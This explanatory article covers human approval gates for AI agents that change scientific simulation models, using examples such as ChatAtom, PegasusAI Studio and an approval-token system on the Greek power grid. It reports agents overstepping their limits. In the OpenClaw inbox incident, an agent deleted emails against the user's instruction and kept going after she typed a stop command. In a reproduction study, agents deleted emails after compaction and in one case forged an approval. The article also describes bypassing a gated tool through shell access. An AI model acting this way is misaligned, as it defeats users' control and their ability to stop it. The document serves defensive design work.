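# Human confirmation of AI-proposed changes to scientific simulation models

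## What it means to confirm an AI-proposed model change

Human confirmation is a safeguard for scientific work in which AI software changes simulation models. A simulation model consists of equations, parameter values, starting and boundary conditions, and numerical settings that a computer runs to imitate a real system, such as an epidemic or a reactor core. Scientists can now ask an AI agent in ordinary language to change such a model. The agent is a large language model (LLM) connected to tools that let it read and change files and run programs. With this safeguard, the agent only drafts the change, and the simulation model stays unchanged until a person approves it.

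The check matters because people act on what these models compute. *ASKEM*, a programme summary from DARPA, the US military's research agency, calls computational models and simulators "the primary artifacts for encoding, propagating, and applying expert knowledge", and points out that hardly anyone would build a new aircraft or rocket without exhaustive simulation first. A wrong number in such a model can end up in a design or a public-health plan. Whether human confirmation prevents that depends on what the person is shown and whether they examine it. Researchers have measured much of this in other settings, mainly with coding agents and office tasks.

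### The parts of a simulation model

Take an invented example, a model of an epidemic in a city of one million people. It sorts everyone into three groups: susceptible, infected and recovered. Two equations move people between the groups each day:

- new infections = transmission rate × infected people × susceptible share of the population
- recoveries = recovery rate × infected people

The two rates are the model's parameters. The transmission rate is 0.3 per day and the recovery rate 0.1 per day, so an infection lasts ten days on average and each early case infects 0.3 × 10 = 3 other people. The starting condition is ten infected people, with everyone else susceptible. Boundary conditions fix what happens at the edges of the system. In this model, the boundary condition is that nobody enters or leaves the city, whereas a model of heat in a wall would need a temperature for each face. The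 numerical settings set how finely the computer divides time and when it stops.

Research models have the same parts in far larger numbers. In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) counted roughly 275 element types and nearly 3,000 attributes that may appear in an input file for GEOS, a simulator engineers use to study underground carbon dioxide storage. The parts also constrain one another. The mesh, which divides space into cells, has to suit the numerical method, and the initial conditions have to agree with the chosen material laws. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes the same burden for newcomers to MOOSE, an open-source platform for coupled physical processes. It says they must settle equations, discretisation, solver settings and boundary conditions all at once, and that each choice can produce a simulation that finishes without error but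 computes the wrong physics.

### How an agent changes a model

Stella is a commercial package for system dynamics, a method that represents a system as stocks (such as the number of infected people) and the flows between them. The epidemic model above is a typical use of this method. Version 4.3, which its maker, isee systems, presented in mid-2026, added a conversational agent. *LLM-based Framework for Generating and Verifying Parallel DEVS Statecharts* (2026) reports that MathWorks is also adding generative assistants to Simulink, its package for control and physical systems.

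The agent can access the model only through the tools listed in isee systems' *AI Tools and Actions*. To lower the transmission rate, it could call `get_current_model` to fetch the model and any syntax errors or unit warnings, and then `edit_variables` to change the parameter. `edit_relationships` changes the causal links between variables, and `edit_specs` changes the time span and the integration method, which is the procedure for stepping the equations forward. The agent calls `update_model` to send its changes to the user's copy of Stella, then `run_model` to start a simulation and `get_variable_data` to get the results. It can then revise the model and repeat these steps.

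The isee systems help pages on its AI assistant describe no step in which a person must approve a change. The company describes ways to follow, interrupt and review the assistant's work, but none of them holds a change back until the user has looked at it. According to isee systems' *AI Assistant*, the agent builds or edits the model and tells the user what it is doing, and the user can read a log and press a button to interrupt the current request. When the agent pushes a change through `update_model`, the user can inspect the evolving model, but the change is already in it. isee systems' *Using AI to Support Model Building* explains that the user can afterwards edit or delete anything the assistant added. Since version 4.0, Stella has also kept an AI Usage Report, which helps authors and teachers tell where the parts of a model came from. In *Merlin* (2026), which announces an agent for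 experienced modellers, isee systems argues that users can trust the agent because every action leaves something the modeller can inspect and the modeller keeps authority over every assumption.

A user who wants to consider changes before they take effect can choose the assistant's Discuss mode, where it only makes suggestions and the user edits the model by hand.

It is uncertain how many errors a person confirming changes would have to catch. Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026), in *BEAMS*, tested the open-source engines that Stella's assistant draws on (Schoenberg is also Stella's lead developer). They paired the engine that builds runnable models with each of seven LLMs. Nine tests required adding stated relationships to an existing model, leaving the old ones intact and adding nothing else. The pairings passed between four and eight of these. In seven tests on correcting models with known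 errors, no pairing passed more than three. The tests are few, newer LLMs have since replaced the ones used, and an engine that answers once has less chance to correct itself than an agent that can run the model and try again. Even so, failures to make a simple addition cleanly were not rare.

Tools for editing a model by request predate Stella's agent. In September 2022, DARPA chose research teams for ASKEM (Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling), a programme to help experts maintain, reuse and adapt simulation models (DARPA, 2022). One tool from the programme, described in DARPA ASKEM's *mira_model_edit*, accepted requests such as adding a transition named "vaccine" from susceptible to recovered at a given rate. It had separate operations for adding a process, updating a parameter, replacing a rate law and resetting the model to its original state. It returned blocks of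 code, often with explanations for the user.

### From request to record

Suppose the user of the epidemic model types the request "cut contacts by 30%", meaning from the start of the run. The agent turns the request into a proposed edit, a specific change that has not yet taken effect. Here, the edit is a new value for the transmission rate. The software can show it as a diff, which displays exactly what would change between the old version and the new one. The user then accepts or rejects the edit. If the user accepts, the software writes the new value into the model, runs it, and adds to the audit trail, a lasting record of what the agent proposed, what the user approved or rejected, and what the software executed, with names and times.

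Confirmation is a person's explicit approval of a specific proposed edit or run, given before it takes effect. An approval gate is the point in the software that blocks the action until it has a record of that approval. In Stella, the natural place for a gate would be just before `update_model`.

Several familiar practices resemble confirmation but don't replace it. One is the clarifying question. isee systems' *Socrates* (2026) introduces Stella's agent for beginners, which asks what problem the user wants to understand and what lies inside the system's boundary, and checks its understanding before it builds anything. These questions are useful, but a user who answers "yes, a 30% cut" has approved the agent's interpretation before any edit exists, and the agent can still write the wrong number.

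Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish users who act as consultants from those who act as approvers. A consultant supplies preferences and expertise, while an approver signs off on something the agent has already chosen. In their example, an agent writing a research report may ask a consultant what the report should look like, but with an approver it picks a format and waits for a yes. Their approver also provides passwords and deals with failures that stop the agent, so the role is wider than confirmation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the long history of such graded scales to the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea vehicles.

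Review after the fact also differs from confirmation. At the far end of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is an observer who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise steer the agent. Stella's users have much more control, since they can interrupt the agent and undo its work. But undoing an edit does not recover the computing time used by a long run or withdraw a graph that a colleague has already shown in a talk.

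A general instruction, such as "be careful with the parameters" or "ask me before big changes", comes before the edit, but it refers to no particular edit and relies on the LLM to apply it. Stella's users can write a workflow for the agent, which isee systems' *Customizing the AI Agent* describes as a set of steps in plain English. A user could add a step that tells the agent to wait for approval. This would influence the LLM but would not prevent it from calling `update_model` without approval, and isee systems warns that with such workflows "what comes out the other end is a bit unpredictable".

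Some designers think scientists should do more than confirm changes. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for simulating societies, gives the researcher "not a veto over agent proposals but authorship of the edit itself". This reflects a fair objection to confirmation, which is that a person who can only approve or refuse has power only over what the agent proposes. But authorship takes more of the researcher's time, and saving that time is usually the reason for using an agent.

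### Three standards for a changed model

The person confirming a change can check whether the changed model runs, whether it is physically consistent, and whether it answers the scientist's question. A model can meet the earlier standards but fail a later one.

If the agent misspells the name of the transmission rate, the software reports an undefined variable and the model does not run. A model that runs can still be physically inconsistent. Suppose the agent lowers the number of people who leave the susceptible group by 30% but does not lower the number who enter the infected group. The simulation runs to the end, but the city's total population grows when it should stay constant. A routine that adds up the three groups every day would detect this error, but it could not show whether the model answers what the scientist wanted to know.

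Taverniers and colleagues built this separation into their agent system for carbon dioxide storage. One check tests whether the input file has a structure that the simulator accepts. Others test whether its values are physically admissible and, after the run, whether the mass of stored carbon dioxide has increased by the amount injected. A further group compares the setup and the results with the request. In their example, a plausible permeability (the ease with which fluid moves through rock) is assigned to the wrong region, an error that no limit on permissible values can expose. The standards overlap a little. Lie, Torben and colleagues (2026), describing their agent JutulGPT in *Talking to your simulator*, note that mature simulators enforce many physical constraints during the run, so a completed run is some evidence of consistency, though not evidence that it answers the right question.

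The epidemic request shows how a change can fail only the last standard. The transmission rate is the number of contacts per day multiplied by the chance that a contact passes on the infection. Cutting contacts by 30% leaves 70% of them, so the rate should fall from 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. An agent that cuts contacts *to* 30% writes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If *R*, the number of people each early case infects, is above 1, the share *z* of the city that eventually catches the disease follows from *z* = 1 − exp(−*Rz*).

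| Version of the model | Transmission rate per day | Infected by each early case | Eventually infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.3 | 3 | about 94% |
| Correct edit | 0.21 | 2.1 | about 82% |
| Misread edit | 0.09 | 0.9 | no epidemic; about 100 people in all |

Both edited versions run, keep the population at one million, and never produce a negative number of people. But an official who relied on the misread version would conclude that a 30% cut in contacts stops the epidemic, when in this model stopping it takes a cut of more than two thirds.

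No error message appears because the simulator never receives the request. It produces an error when its input breaks a rule built into the software, for example by using an unknown name, omitting a value or including an equation that it cannot solve. The number 0.09 breaks no rule because it is a valid transmission rate, although it answers a different question. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in simulation generally, a solver that converges has solved some system of equations, which may not be the one the scientist intended. Its example is a model of a substance diffusing around a cavity. Five versions each differ from the request in one place (one leaves out a source, another has the wrong starting state), and all five run to completion with plausible pictures.

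Song and colleagues also measured how often this happens. Their benchmark, MooseBench, contains 220 requests for MOOSE simulations, each with an input file written by an expert, and a program compares the equations in the LLM's file with those in the expert's. Among the files that ran, 41% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from the expert's problem, as did 59% from GPT-5.4 and 60% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Newer models were not reliably better. In a variant where the model first wrote down the specification it meant to follow, the figure was 68% for GPT-6 Sol and 30% for GPT-6.1 Terra. When Song and colleagues solved a subset of the cases, 56 of the 63 departing files that could be compared gave results more than 1% away from the expert's, against 6 of 48 files that passed every check. A successful run is therefore weak evidence that a model is correct. These rates are for whole input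 files, which the models wrote in one attempt and, for the OpenAI models, with extended reasoning switched off, so they give little indication of how often an agent gets a single parameter wrong.

The size of a mistake affects whether anyone notices it. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a time step of 2 femtoseconds in a simulation of moving atoms. A step of 1 femtosecond only wastes computing time, and a step of 10 crashes the simulation at once. A step of 3 corrupts the result but leaves no trace in the output, so only someone who reads the script can find the mistake. Agents do not reliably spot such mistakes themselves. In *MDGYM* (2026), a benchmark of molecular simulations, 22% of Claude Opus 4.8's failures and 38% of GPT 5.5's came from not recognising a physically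 wrong result or not choosing a suitable analysis.

A person who knows what the request meant can check the proposed change against that meaning, which the simulator cannot do. In the engineering simulations of *MarkovSim* (2026), a reviewer standing in for the engineer made 27 corrections. All of them concerned what the engineer intended to model, such as the direction of a load, and none concerned the software. For the epidemic model, the person has to see the proposed value of 0.09 and compare it with 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.21, before approving the change.

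## Which decisions are put to the person, and when

Whether the person sees the value 0.09 depends on what they must approve. An agent usually forms a plan, writes an edit or a complete script, and then starts a run, sometimes followed by many more. A designer can put an approval gate at any of these stages. At an early gate, the person can change the approach with little rework, but many of the details are not settled until later, when there may be hundreds of lines of them to read.

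### Five objects of approval

| Object of approval | What the person can judge | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Plan: a description of the intended change | Whether the agent has understood the question and chosen a sensible approach | How the agent will turn the plan into code, and any value that the plan omits |
| Single edit: one change to the model, ideally with a diff | Whether the new value or equation is right, next to the old one | Whether it fits with later edits, and which runs will use it |
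| Full script: the complete input file for a simulation | Every setting in the file, and whether the settings agree with one another | Anything the file leaves to the simulator, and where and how often the script will run |
| Run: the start of one simulation | The cost and the choice of machine, and the model itself only if the prompt displays it | The result, and what people will conclude from it |
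| Series of runs: many simulations under one approval | The goal, the common script and the range allowed for each varying parameter | The values in each run, which the agent picks as it goes along |

In the earlier epidemic request, the agent sets the transmission rate to 0.09 instead of 0.21. Its plan might correctly read "lower the transmission rate to represent a 30% cut in contacts, starting on day 0", which the user would have every reason to approve. The agent makes the mistake afterwards, when it calculates the new rate. The plan would expose the mistake only if it gave the new value or already contained the misreading ("reduce contacts *to* 30%"). Reviewing the plan is better suited to catching a different error, such as a cut that starts on day 30.

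The user has the best chance of catching the error when reviewing the single edit. The diff puts 0.3 and 0.09 side by side, and the user can tell with one multiplication that 0.09 is wrong. The full script also contains 0.09, but among all the other settings and without the old value for comparison. But the full script shows things the diff leaves out, such as a later line that resets the transmission rate on day 50.

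A request to approve a run may not expose the error. The question "Run the epidemic model for 300 days?" does not include the transmission rate, so the user can answer it sensibly without knowing that the model has changed. An epidemic that never starts might make them suspicious, but only after the run is over, and a user who hoped that the measure would work may be pleased rather than suspicious.

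With a series of runs, the user approves a formula instead of a number. Suppose the user wants to compare cuts in contacts from 10% to 80%. The correct transmission rate is 0.3 × (1 − cut), but the agent misreads the request and uses 0.3 × cut. Both formulas give 0.15 for a 50% cut, so a user who checks only the middle of the range will find nothing wrong. For a 10% cut, they give 0.27 and 0.03. Limits on the transmission rate would not help much, since any range wide enough for the correct series would admit most of the wrong values. The results of the series can reveal an error that a single run might not, because they would show larger cuts producing larger epidemics, which is absurd. However, the user would see these results only after approving the series.

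### ChatAtom: a plan, a script and a run

ChatAtom (Mohanty, Du and colleagues, 2026) is an agent system for molecular dynamics, the simulation of how atoms move in a material. It needs the user's approval at several stages of a single simulation.

The user first reviews the plan, before any script exists, and can ask for changes over several turns. In one ChatAtom demonstration, the request was "simulate crack propagation in copper at 300 K", which gives only the material, the temperature and the phenomenon. The agent proposed the size of the copper block, the boundary conditions, the shape of the crack, how fast to pull the block apart, how long each phase should last, and the interatomic potential, which is the formula for the forces between atoms. The agent picks the potential from a list of published ones instead of relying on the LLM's memory, and the user can name a different one.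 When the user asked for a shorter, narrower crack made by a different method, the revised plan showed each new value against the one it replaced, so it served partly as a diff.

Once the user accepts the plan, one LLM call writes the input script for the LAMMPS simulator and another reviews it. If the review finds errors, the LLM tries again, for up to three attempts in total. The interface then shows the script to the user, who can edit it before it runs. A user who spots a wrong number can therefore correct it instead of rejecting the whole script.

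This second look is necessary because an LLM writes the script after the user has approved the plan, and the script may differ from the plan. The reviewer checks the script against a fixed set of rules for writing LAMMPS input. Mohanty and colleagues suggest, as future work, that ChatAtom could also compare the script with the approved plan and point out consequential choices. For now, finding discrepancies is mainly up to the user.

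The last approval starts the run. The user chooses between the local machine and a computing cluster. For a cluster, the agent also prepares and displays a batch script, which tells the cluster how to run the job. The agent doesn't transfer or submit anything until the user agrees.

The copper demonstration also shows that an approval can mean little when the person sees a choice but not its consequences. The user accepted ChatAtom's suggestion to make the crack by deleting 200 atoms from the middle of the block. This left a blunt notch two atomic layers thick, where a real crack would have a sharp tip. Because the boundary conditions were periodic, the simulated block repeated endlessly in every direction, and the notch recurred every 18 nanometres. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation described an array of interacting notches in a perfect crystal, not crack growth in ordinary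 metal. A specialist could have worked this out from the block size, crack geometry and periodic boundaries listed in the plan, but ChatAtom is also meant for non-specialists.

### One approval for fifteen runs

ChatAtom makes an exception for what its developers call a campaign, in which the agent searches for the best conditions by running one simulation after another. The user first approves the design of the search, the range of each parameter that may vary, and a template script for every run. The agent then proceeds alone until it reaches a set number of runs or a target value, or until three runs in a row fail. The user can pause or cancel the campaign at any time.

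In the published example, the goal was to minimise crack growth in copper under tension. The agent could vary the temperature from 100 to 700 kelvin, the initial crack length from 10% to 50% of the block, and the strain rate (how fast the block stretches) from 0.1% to 2% per picosecond, a trillionth of a second. The template fixed everything else. The agent completed all fifteen runs, recording its reasoning before each one. The fifth run, with all three parameters at their lowest values, showed no measurable crack growth.

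It makes sense to ask only once here because the scripts differ in only three numbers, so fourteen more approvals would give the user little new to read. Fixing the rest of the script also makes the runs comparable, because the agent cannot change anything else between them. But a flaw in the template then affects every run. In this example, the template's loading phase always lasts 15 picoseconds, whatever the strain rate. The block stretches by 0.1% × 15 = 1.5% at the lowest rate and by 2% × 15 = 30% at the highest. This matters for the conclusion because the slow runs stretch the copper much less, as well as more slowly.

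Three of the runs differ only in strain rate, with the temperature at 100 kelvin and the crack at its shortest:

| Strain rate per picosecond | Total stretch after 15 picoseconds | Growth in crack surface (square ångströms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 0 |
| 0.2% | 3% | 384 |
| 0.5% | 7.5% | 1,041 |

In its final report, the agent ranked strain rate as the most important of the three parameters. But the runs differed in total stretch as well as strain rate, so they cannot separate the effect of pulling faster from the effect of pulling further. Mohanty and colleagues already caution that the ranking rests on a small system, short timescales and high strain rates, and the unequal stretch is another reason to doubt it.

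Approving each run separately would probably not have helped, because each was a legitimate simulation with a strain rate within the agreed range. The problem was that the duration was fixed while the strain rate varied, and the user could have seen both when approving the template. A person who approves a series has to judge whether the runs will be comparable in the way the question requires, which is harder than checking that each setting is reasonable.

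### PegasusAI Studio: free edits, gated submissions

PegasusAI Studio requires human confirmation at different points. In this web-based environment, scientists use coding agents to build and run workflows, which are chains of computing jobs, on shared research computers. Most of its published cases analyze measurements, such as reconstructing a black-hole image, rather than change simulation models. But a workflow can include a simulation, and the same confirmation points would apply to it.

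*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of autonomy. At *assist*, the agent answers questions and proposes changes, which the user applies. At *approve*, the default, the agent edits files and runs commands itself but needs confirmation for certain actions. At *autopilot*, it acts without confirmation.

At the approve level, the agent can read files and logs and edit anything in the user's workflow and data folders without confirmation. Writing anywhere else in the user's home directory always requires confirmation, because the agent's own configuration is stored there and an unnoticed change to it could loosen the agent's permissions.

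Submitting a workflow also requires confirmation every time, even if the user has switched off prompts for routine commands. The shared computers treat a job from the agent as a job from the user. It runs with the user's credentials and can use the user's computing time. Because agents may start actions that the user never individually specified, Thareja and colleagues combine the shared identity with explicit controls.

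In the black-hole case, the first two runs failed because some required software packages were missing. The agent diagnosed the problem, rebuilt the packages with the user's approval and resubmitted the workflow, which completed all 55 jobs. Less than an hour had passed since the first failure, and the user had typed two messages. Resubmitting after a repair might one day need no approval, but Thareja and colleagues first want evidence that agents can do it reliably without human correction. Studio keeps records of failed runs for this purpose, but when they wrote, there was no user feedback to evaluate, and most users were Studio's developers and their collaborators.

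The gap in this arrangement is that the agent can change the epidemic model's transmission rate from 0.3 to 0.09 without asking anyone, if the model file is in the workflow folder. The user is first prompted at submission, when they are thinking about whether to start a job. Studio has a form that displays a workflow's adjustable settings. A user who launches the run from that form would see the rate if it is one of those settings, but not if it is written directly into the code. At the assist level, the user would have to enter 0.09 themselves, so they would see the number, though they might not question it.

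Requiring confirmation only for edits outside the project folder makes sense for protecting a computer account, since damage inside the folder stays there. It is less suitable for a scientific model, because the folder contains the model's equations and parameters.

### The Code_Aster framework: every setting before the run

In a third arrangement, the agent asks about all the settings together. In the master's thesis *Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support and Visualization for LLM-Assisted Structural Simulations* (Politecnico di Torino), Yarmohamadi connects an agent to Code_Aster, a program that calculates how structures bend under load. The engineer describes a beam in ordinary language, and the agent asks for any of eight settings that are missing, such as the beam's length, the stiffness of its material and the applied force. The agent may use default values only if the engineer explicitly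 asks for them.

When all eight settings are known, the agent lists them with their units and asks for confirmation. If the engineer wants a change, the agent updates the list and asks again. Once the engineer confirms, software creates the geometry, divides the beam into elements, writes the input files, runs the solver and draws the results without the engineer. Each confirmation covers one run, and automatic reruns are forbidden, so the agent could not conduct a campaign like ChatAtom's.

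The engineer never has to approve a script. This is reasonable because fixed code, not the LLM, writes the input files from the confirmed numbers and converts the units, for example from 3 metres to the 3,000 millimetres that the solver receives. That code could contain errors, but they would be the same every time, and a developer could test for them in advance. ChatAtom cannot skip script approval because its LLM may write a different script each time it receives the same plan.

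A comparable summary for the epidemic model would include the line "transmission rate: 0.09 per day". A user who remembers that the rate was 0.3 would see that the new value is wrong. Adding the old value, as ChatAtom's revised plans do, would make the comparison easier.

The approach depends on a short list. The framework handles only two types of beam with one load each, so eight numbers can cover much of the model. A list of every attribute available in a research simulator such as GEOS could run to thousands of lines, and nobody would read it carefully. Yarmohamadi's five case studies tested whether the system followed its confirmation rules and calculated correctly, but not whether engineers notice a wrong number in the summary.

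### What should trigger a request for approval

These systems differ in more than the object of approval. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins. The products were mainly coding agents and other general-purpose agents, and 15 of the 21 asked for approval while the agent was working. Wang and colleagues compare such approvals along six dimensions:

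- the object of approval, such as a command, a file change or a plan
- the granularity, meaning how much one approval covers, from a single command to a whole session
- the trigger that makes the software stop and ask
- the possible responses, which may include editing the proposal or approving all similar actions in future
- the method of limiting how many prompts the person receives
- the information that the person sees when deciding

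They found that most products ask the person to approve individual commands, and often show little more than the command itself. More informative displays, such as diffs and plans, usually accompany the rarer requests to approve file changes and plans.

The choice of trigger is especially important for scientific models. Some products ask for confirmation before every action. This would catch the edit to 0.09, but Wang and colleagues note that a single programming task can then produce dozens of prompts. Other products ask only when a command matches a known dangerous pattern or when the agent tries to leave a sandbox, an isolated area that limits which files and networks it can reach. Changing a parameter meets neither condition. Some systems estimate how risky an action is, but an estimate designed for computer security would not be designed to distinguish 0.09 from 0.21. An agent can also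 ask when its own confidence is low, which might help when it recognises that a request is ambiguous, but not when it has confidently misread one. Short of asking about everything, the most dependable trigger would be a rule that the user writes for this purpose, such as "always ask before changing a parameter".

A standing rule like this is set in advance and covers a whole class of actions. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a common way to combine standing rules with human approval. The software first checks whether a rule forbids the action, then whether a rule allows it. If no rule does either, the user decides. For the epidemic model, the rules might forbid deleting the original case data and allow the agent to read files and draw graphs, so the user would decide only on changes to the model.

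Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether someone can undo them (reversibility) and how much damage they do if they are wrong (impact). Renaming a column in a graph is reversible and has little impact, so the agent can go ahead. Deleting the only copy of a dataset is irreversible and serious, so a rule should forbid it or at least send the decision to the user. Coarse categories will stop many harmless actions, while very fine ones take a lot of work to maintain. Huang and Zhou checked that their broader framework could describe agent systems in fields such as lending and healthcare, but they did not measure how many bad actions this kind of sorting prevents.

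### When an edit is reversible but its consequences are not

The edit to the transmission rate is a hard case for this method. It looks safe by both criteria, because anyone can change 0.09 back to 0.3 in a second and the new value has no effect until someone runs the model. Running a model this small and graphing the results also look safe, since both are almost immediate and cost nothing. But if the user then puts the graph into a briefing and an official announces that a 30% cut in contacts will stop the epidemic, restoring the old value will not withdraw the announcement or undo what people did because of it.

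The software classified every step as harmless. Huang and Zhou recognise that individually safe actions can be dangerous together, and they recommend layers of containment, including file and network restrictions and spending caps. These measures limit what an agent can do to computers and budgets, but they do not prevent a person from leaving the system with a false conclusion.

Reversibility can't be judged from the file alone, because an edit is easy to undo only until a run uses it, and the run is easy to repeat only until someone acts on its result. It would be better to classify changes by what depends on the changed value. Changes to equations, parameters, and starting or boundary conditions can alter the scientific answer, so they would go to the user even though the edits are easy to reverse, while changes to colours, labels and comments would not. This would also correct a bias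 in gates based on how much computation a simulation needs. Those gates send large simulations to a person and let small ones through, although a small epidemic model may influence more lives than a large simulation of copper.

Modelling involves a lot of trial and error. A scientist may try forty transmission rates in an afternoon and discard nearly all of them, so confirming each one would be a nuisance with little benefit. One alternative is to let the agent experiment freely on a copy of the model and ask for approval before any result leaves it. The software would then show every difference between the copy and the last version the user approved. In the epidemic example, the user might see a single changed line, from 0.3 to 0.09, before the graph reached the briefing. This works only if results leave through the software, since a user could bypass the approval step by taking a screenshot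 of the graph.

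## How software enforces a required approval

A scientist who wants to approve every parameter change can tell the agent to "confirm before acting" or set a rule in the software that carries out the agent's tool calls. With either method, an agent that follows instructions might propose lowering the transmission rate from 0.3 to 0.21, wait, and write the new value once the scientist agrees. Only the software rule is an approval gate. If the agent ignores an instruction to confirm, its call still goes through, but the rule keeps the rate at 0.3 until the scientist approves, however many times the agent requests the change.

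### The deleted inbox

An incident involving email made this difference widely known. Summer Yue, director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" at Meta (Fortune, 2026), was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on its user's computer. She wrote in a post on 23 February 2026 that she had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). This had worked well on a small test inbox, but in her real inbox the agent started deleting emails.

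Yue's screenshots show her asking at 6:00 pm what was going on and typing "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands to delete old messages. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Like the original instruction, the stop messages worked only if the agent acted on them.

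Yue blamed compaction, in which the software replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary and the agent continues from that. This is done because an LLM can process only a limited amount of text at once. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the summary lost her instruction.

One incident cannot confirm that diagnosis, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the situation under controlled conditions in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent nearly the same instruction, a mailbox of 460 emails and a deletion tool with no approval gate. A scripted user told the agent to keep going but never authorised a deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

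The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). These percentages are rough because the 100 sessions came from only 20 different summaries. When the scripted user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one of these, it wrote its own statement resembling an approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. Losing the instruction therefore explains most of the deletions but not all of them.

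The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, which is no longer a leading model, but newer models also lose instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (October 2026) reports that leading agents given three rules to keep during long tasks had lost about one of them after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The agents kept track of their goal and progress because they could re-read their files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. Similarly, after a long afternoon, a modelling agent could look up the current transmission rate in the model file, but not the request to ask before changing it.

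Wang, Zhang and colleagues added a small LLM that picks out lasting instructions as the user gives them, stores them separately, and attaches them to every later summary. This preserved 93% of instructions on average, compared with 17% under ordinary compaction. In multiple-choice tests, an LLM working from the expanded summaries chose the permitted action in 93 to 96% of cases. That is a large improvement for a preference such as metric units, but it still leaves several failures in every hundred cases for a rule that nobody should ever break.

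### Closing the other routes

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) takes Yue's case as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. Yan instead proposes a proxy, a program that receives each of the agent's tool calls and forwards it, blocks it, or asks the user first. Yan's proxy sorts tools by their general capabilities and does not examine the values in each call, so it would treat 0.21 and 0.09 alike. This is enough if the rule is to send every parameter change to the user.

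OpenClaw's developers make the same distinction. Their security documentation calls the instructions in an agent's system prompt "soft guidance only" and assigns hard enforcement to other parts of the software, including rules on which tools the agent may use and approvals for individual commands. By default, however, commands run on the user's computer without an approval prompt, which the documentation describes as intentional for a personal assistant. Yue did not say in her post whether she had changed that setting. If she had not, her typed instruction may have been the only thing protecting the inbox from the agent.

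Requiring approval for a tool is not enough if the agent can make the same change another way. Suppose the software requires approval for the epidemic model's `set_parameter` tool. If the agent can also use a command line, it can replace 0.3 with 0.09 in the model file without calling `set_parameter`. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* warns that denying the agent the tool for writing files does not make its shell commands read-only. The remedy is to stop the agent's account from writing to the model file and let only the program behind the approval gate do so.

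The agent must also be unable to weaken the approval requirement. For example, OpenClaw's tool for changing its own configuration rejects changes to the approval settings. The software also needs a safe default for when nobody is available to approve a request. If OpenClaw needs an approval but cannot reach a screen to request it, it denies the command by default. A simulation agent's overnight run would then be still waiting or refused in the morning, which is inconvenient but leaves the model as the scientist last approved it.

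### Approval tokens on the Greek power grid

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) gives the fullest description of an approval gate on a scientific simulation. Its system connects an LLM to a digital twin of the Greek electricity transmission grid, which is a simulation model fed with measurements from the grid. The model has 35 connection points (buses), 46 lines and 20 loads. Grid operators can ask in ordinary language for past measurements, the network's state at a given hour, or what would happen if a line failed.

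The LLM has nine tools, three of which require approval. One simulates the loss of chosen power lines, and the other two start forecasts. Mylonas and colleagues require approval for these three because they classify them as having side effects, a category that covers changing the system's state, sending notifications and starting outside processes. None of the nine tools changes the equations of the grid model. The line-outage simulation comes closest, since it calculates how the network would behave with part of it switched off.

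A request for a gated simulation goes through these steps:

1. The LLM writes a structured action, a short block of data with the name of a tool and its arguments, such as the lines to switch off. The only other thing it may produce is a final answer. The software reads the block as data and never executes it as code.
2. The software checks that the tool is on the whitelist, the list of permitted tools, and that the arguments have the right form. It rejects an unknown tool or an impossible date before anything runs.
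3. If the tool has side effects, the software suspends the call. It issues an approval token, a code that is valid for one use, and displays an approval prompt with an explanation.
4. The operator confirms by clicking in the dashboard. Typing "yes" in the chat does not count.
5. The click sends the token to a separate part of the software, which checks it and runs the call that the LLM proposed earlier.

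The software ties each token to one user, one session, one tool and one set of arguments. By default, a token expires after 300 seconds. When a token is used, the software removes it in one indivisible step from a store that all the server's processes share, so if two requests present the same token at the same instant, only one succeeds.

A chat is a poor place to record consent because the LLM can write there too and, as the inbox experiment showed, can produce something that looks like the user's approval. In the grid system, the operator clicks to approve in a dashboard, which sends the approval to the checking software without passing it through the LLM. The LLM also has no command line and no direct access to the simulator or the databases, so it cannot use the side routes described above.

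The software records the use of a token and the completion of the authorised call as separate events. If an operator approves a simulation and the solver then fails, the audit trail shows an approval without a completed run. The trail also includes blocked requests, rejected or expired tokens, and the arguments, status, duration and output of each call, grouped by session. Anyone investigating an incident can therefore tell whether the operator refused a simulation, never answered the prompt, or approved a run that failed.

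### A token for 0.21

The same design would also work for the epidemic model. The user asks the agent to cut contacts by 30%, and the agent correctly proposes `set_parameter` with the arguments "transmission rate" and 0.21. The software suspends the call and issues a token for that call.

| What happens next | Result |
|---|---|
| The user clicks "approve" within five minutes | The software writes 0.21, once |
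| The agent tries to write 0.09 with the same token | Refused, because the arguments differ |
| The agent tries to start a 300-day run with it | Refused, because the tool differs |
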